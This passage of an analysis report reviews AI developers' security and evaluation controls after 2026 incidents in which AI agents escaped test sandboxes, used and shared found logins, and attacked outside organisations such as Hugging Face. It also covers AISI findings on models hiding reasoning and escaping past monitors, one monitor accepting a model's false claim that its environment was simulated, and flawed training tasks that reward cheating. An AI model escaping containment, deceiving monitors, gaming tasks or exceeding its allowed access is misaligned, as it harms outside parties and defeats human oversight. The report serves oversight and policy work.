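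A contractor that serves several industrial plants creates a similar risk. The first companies that Stuxnet infected in Iran were contractors of this kind. Even a customer that checks its own network thoroughly still depends on how carefully the contractor looks after the contractor's equipment. Customers may also overestimate their protection if each assumes that the others have already examined the contractor. There is no public evidence that the AI developers made this assumption, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection for months.

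Sharing a tester can also speed up the response to a fault. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on July 27, and two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of OpenAI's own incidents. Irregular then paused the evaluations and added safeguards to the environment. If the developers had used different testers whose environments had the same fault, each developer would have had to find it separately.

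The comparison with Stuxnet fails in several ways. Nobody attacked Irregular, and its error did not copy itself from one customer to the next. The contractors in Iran could carry harmful code into their customers' plants. The AI developers' models worked in an environment that Irregular had built, and the harm fell on organisations that had hired neither Irregular nor the developers. An AI developer also has less to lose directly from a poorly isolated test, so it has a weaker incentive to check than a plant owner whose own machines are at risk from a contractor's laptop.

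AISI's incident also shows that the same kind of failure can occur in several places without a shared supplier. AISI had worked with Irregular on earlier research, but it ran the July test in its own environment and had chosen to allow internet access. The common factor in the tests was that evaluators had become used to reducing models' safeguards and giving them hard hacking tasks without watching them closely. AISI describes its own decisions to allow internet access and disable classifiers as common in the field. Switching to another supplier would not protect a developer if the new one worked the same way.

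## Controls adopted or proposed at AI companies, 2025 to 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its security, which where necessary took priority over other work, including research. The company redirected about 150 product engineers and paused most new features. But the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Since July, Anthropic and OpenAI have focused much more on what a model can reach during a test.

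### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest protection for model weights is to keep few copies and let few people reach them. Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. Standing access continues between tasks, which is convenient for staff but also helps anyone who steals their logins. Automated accounts matter because a program with the right permissions can copy a file as easily as an employee can. Anthropic did not publish how many accounts remain, so outsiders can't compare the number with RAND's suggestion that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights.

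OpenAI also tightened access to weights after the Hugging Face incident. It overlooked one running version when it first locked down its research models, so an up-to-date register of every copy would help.

Two-person approval limits what an employee can do alone. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a second person's approval for access to weights. An employee trying to steal the weights then needs an accomplice, a colleague's login or a convincing excuse. The best evidence for this control comes from the Snowden case. The House Intelligence Committee thought a similar rule for removable media would have greatly reduced the loss. Approval works less well for automated systems that move weights routinely, because nobody can examine every transfer.

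Encrypted processing, or confidential computing, would hide weights from a cloud supplier's administrators even while the model runs, and give the decryption key only to hardware running approved software. It could also keep readable weights out of crash records, though engineers would then have less information for debugging. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes the technology as promising but needing research and investment to work at the necessary scale. Confidential computing can't stop approved software from releasing the weights if that software has a flaw.

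### How much time a rate limit buys

Anthropic's 2025 controls included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. It called these limits preliminary.

A terabyte is eight trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second it takes 800 seconds to send, or about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits a second it takes 800,000 seconds, or just over nine days. RAND recommended assuming that a thief might need to take only a tenth of the full size, which shortens these times considerably:

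| Outbound limit | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for a tenth of it | Amount that leaves in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds | 4.5 terabytes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 450 gigabytes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 45 gigabytes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 4.5 gigabytes |

The limit has to apply to the combined traffic of all outgoing connections. If a hundred servers may each send 10 megabits a second, a thief who controls all of them can send a gigabit a second and finish the theft in about two hours.

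A low bandwidth limit need not hurt customers who only receive text. Ten megabits a second can carry roughly 300,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, enough for about 6,000 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second, before allowing for the extra data that connections require. Images and video need far more bandwidth, as does copying a model from one data centre to another. The fast link engineers use for that copying is an obvious target for someone trying to steal the model.

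A rate limit slows a theft, which helps only if somebody detects and stops it in time. A thief could send data at a tenth of the 10-megabit limit, which might look like ordinary traffic, and have the whole terabyte in three months. Anthropic has since set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which leaves fewer permitted connections to watch. Neither measure stops somebody from carrying the data out on a drive.

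Anthropic did not design its 2025 protections to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force has drafted recommendations for reaching RAND's highest security level, which is meant to stop such states. A company can't quickly adopt any that require new buildings or hardware.

### Two layers of network isolation

OpenAI's sandboxes already had outbound controls when its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on July 9 and tried to reach the internet directly, but the controls stopped it. The agent got out through the package server instead.

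OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk or untrusted code, one at the sandbox and one in the wider computing cluster. An agent that gets past the first layer should still face a firewall that the sandbox's software cannot change. Technical controls enforce a ban on direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.

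The one exception is that high-risk work may use a cached internet service when a particular task needs it. Such a service could be fairly safe if it only returned stored copies of web pages. But in May, agents used an OpenAI service with a similar purpose to create a repository on Hugging Face, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much the service in the new plan differs from that one. Other research needs case-by-case approval to fetch live pages.

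OpenAI's two layers match the number RAND set for SL3, although RAND was counting defences against theft of weights. The number of layers matters less than whether they are independent, because two firewalls that accept the same administrator's login can fail together.

OpenAI is building tools that regularly test the layers by using its own models to attack them. It is also adding programs that keep checking whether the controls work, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Ongoing testing is more convincing than a single inspection, since OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July. Much of the plan was unfinished when OpenAI published it in August, and OpenAI has not released results showing how often the new layers stop an agent.

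Anthropic moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and has its unreleased models try to break out of them. It also searched recent internal tests for escapes and found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox software. It did find several wrong settings that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere. Because an earlier search had missed one of the incidents at Irregular, this result is encouraging but not conclusive. The findings suggest that checking settings deserves at least as much effort as looking for unknown flaws.

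### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has extended its monitoring to tests like those it left unmonitored in July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Astra, a more capable model that was unreleased at the time, must be monitored whenever it uses tools.

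The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to larger systems that cost more to run, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

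The new rule shifts the burden of proof to responders who want a test to continue. In June, the responders who let the test continue would have had to show that the alert was false, which it was not. The rule still relies on people, because OpenAI says its teams are expected to pause the flagged process. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) instead reported that the process is "immediately halted" after 30 minutes. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

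The two half-hours allow up to an hour between detection and a pause. That is much faster than on July 19, when OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. It would also have been fast enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, where agents needed most of a day to spread from one machine to whole groups of them. But it would be far too slow to protect a terabyte of weights on an unrestricted connection, because several full copies could leave in an hour at 10 gigabits a second. At 10 megabits a second, less than half a percent of one copy would leave, so the rule and the rate limit are much more useful together.

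Anthropic's new monitor detects when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also replayed its incidents against protections that its customers already had. The hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents at Irregular, and the classifiers that check autonomous coding would have blocked two of them. Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like, so the classifiers may be less effective against unfamiliar attacks.

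People can't read everything these systems flag. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that AI sorts almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before an analyst sees them, while people still make the high-impact decisions. This makes the volume manageable, but an alert the AI wrongly dismisses may never reach a person. One of Anthropic's monitors has already accepted a model's false argument that its environment was simulated.

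### AISI's warning about monitoring

On December 2, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute warned that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the warning, found that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor something to read. The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. Recent models were also better at leaving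 particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study does not show how often models leave content out without being told to.

In a third experiment, the institute asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. It tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, that model escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them. A newer model, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT, escaped without an alert in 32% of its attempts.

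The model was following an instruction to escape, and the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions, so these figures don't mean that nearly half of real escapes would go undetected. The monitor's success with complicated escapes favours strong sandboxes, because a harder escape gives it more to detect. It also suggests that companies should not weaken isolation just because they now monitor their tests.

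Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies locked down their systems quickly after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not improved as fast as the models' capabilities. OpenAI's detectors for internal activity may help because they don't depend on what a model writes, but OpenAI has not yet published how well they work on models that solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

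### Fewer reasons to look for a way out

Isolation and monitoring deal with a model that is already trying to leave. Both companies also want to make such attempts less common, mainly by changing tasks that reward cheating or can't be solved honestly.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to its main training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding shortcuts or being broken. To learn how such tasks affect a model, Anthropic then trained one on 80 real tasks that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

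This is good evidence that flawed training tasks can produce the behaviour, because the comparison included the same model before and after. It is weaker evidence about the real incidents, because the experiment concentrated the flawed tasks far more than ordinary training does, and Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the only cause. The clean-up was incomplete. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic checks as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

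OpenAI is training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Giving models a safe way to stop is easy and plausibly effective, given how Anthropic's research model behaved in replays when it could end a broken task without penalty.

### Terms for outside evaluators

After the errors at Irregular, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It follows the same practices in its own tests. They cover most of what went wrong in July:

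| Term | What Anthropic asks for | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed scope | Every prompt lists permitted targets, actions and network limits, worded as instructions | Models knew only that they supposedly had no internet access |
| Isolation | A hardened sandbox with no internet by default and a check before every evaluation | Nobody noticed an open connection for months |
| Escape test | Under close supervision, the model being tested tries to break out, then stops and reports if it succeeds | A sandbox can contain flaws that its owner doesn't know about |
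| Credentials | The keys for using the model stay outside the test environment | Agents used and shared logins they found |
| Solvable tasks | The evaluator confirms that a solution exists in principle | Agents looked elsewhere when their target was missing |
| Stop conditions | A live monitor ends any run that leaves the agreed scope and alerts a person | Runs continued for up to 34 hours |

The wording of the scope matters because a false claim can mislead a model. If somebody has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" is still a valid instruction, but "You do not have internet access" is untrue, as it was at Irregular.

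These practices come from the company whose models were involved, and no outsider has yet measured whether they reduce incidents. They also include no published deadline for telling the developer, other customers or an injured outsider about a failure. Anthropic reported in July that it had identified its first three incidents on July 24 and notified Irregular and the affected organisations three days later. That is reasonably quick, but a contract should set the deadline in advance, particularly when one evaluator works for several developers.

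AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its July incident. It worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on tighter internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests, and by October 1 it was able to resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI described this as the first phase.

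Evaluators also need clear permission to learn what happened when a test fails. Anthropic's agreement with METR for an independent investigation, which initially runs for eight weeks, lets employees share confidential information and gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Written permission like this could prevent disputes like the one over what OpenAI's dismissed researchers were allowed to tell METR.

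### Legal duties and promises

Most of these controls are voluntary commitments that a company can change. A few laws require some of them, but none of those laws prescribes a rate limit or a particular sandbox.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Relevant requirement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Adequate cybersecurity for the most advanced models and their physical infrastructure; reports of serious incidents | Leaves the technical details open |
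| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | A register of every device and place that holds weights; encryption; a report within five days of a serious security breach, including the loss of weights | Companies can choose another way to comply |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights; reports of critical incidents within 15 days | Companies write their own frameworks |
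| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | The ability to slow or stop a system; incident reports within 15 days | Leaves out structured tests and systems not offered to others |

The EU gained new enforcement powers in August 2026, including the power to fine providers, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu.

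SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. This gives companies a reason to keep the promises in their frameworks vague.

The Act's reporting duty would not clearly cover the July incidents. Stolen weights or a loss of control count as a critical incident only if they cause death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls, but it requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe and excludes tests designed to produce such deception. An incident in which an agent breaks into another company and copies its code might not meet any of these definitions.

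OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code. It kept its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The separation helps outsiders tell which commitments rest on law. The voluntary framework has had some effect. In the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to apply safeguards during development to any model that reached its "Critical" level of risk. On August 7, 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in hacking, it extended monitoring and halted some internal work on the model.

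Members of Congress responded to the Hugging Face attack within two days of OpenAI's announcement. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

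Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts only incidents outside structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The attack began in a test and relied mainly on a model that OpenAI had never released. Excluding tests makes sense when a failure stays inside a sandbox, since developers run tests to find failures, but makes little sense once an outsider is affected. Congress could keep the exception for contained tests and remove it when an agent reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to take part.

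A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. In November, one of its sponsors published a summary of a version that would instead preserve state laws with stronger protections for the public, but Broadband Breakfast found no new bill text to match. SB 53's future may depend on which version Congress adopts. In August, the White House was also working with AI executives on a framework for new models.

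### The cost to research and realistic testing

The new controls use a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Even if OpenAI monitored everything on a cluster, monitoring would take about a sixth of the total (20 units out of every 120), less than the fifth that eWeek described. The share would be smaller still on a cluster that also trains models, because the estimate excludes the computing used to update a model's weights.

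Delays may be a greater burden than computing expenses. OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. In mid-August, many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure environments. OpenAI gave safety research priority in the move. This weakens one of the stronger objections to the pause, that it would delay the work needed to make models safer.

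A company that pays these costs alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic says the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace. Legal duties could do part of this by setting a minimum for every large developer. Fixing a package server is also much cheaper before an attack than after one, and some of this year's spending is for work that companies had put off.

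The effect on testing is harder to judge. Real attackers download tools, look up flaws and rent servers, so a model tested without internet access may do worse than it would if a criminal used it. The developer could then release it with safeguards that are too weak. Evaluators can copy tools and documents into the test environment in advance, but they may not predict what a capable model would look for. They can also simulate the internet, though GPT-6 Astra identified the results as fabricated in most of AISI's simulated challenges.

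Confirming that every task has a solution causes a similar problem. Developers can do this when they plant a flaw in a practice system, but not when they test whether a model can find flaws that no person has found, which is one of the abilities that worry them most. These tests need to let the model give up without a penalty.

Anthropic allows internet access when a test needs it, but first works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. This is a sensible default, since most capture-the-flag tasks can run offline with little loss. Evaluators can save live connections for the few questions that need them, with a person watching and a short list of permitted destinations. An open connection makes the test more realistic, which benefits the developer, but much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to the test.
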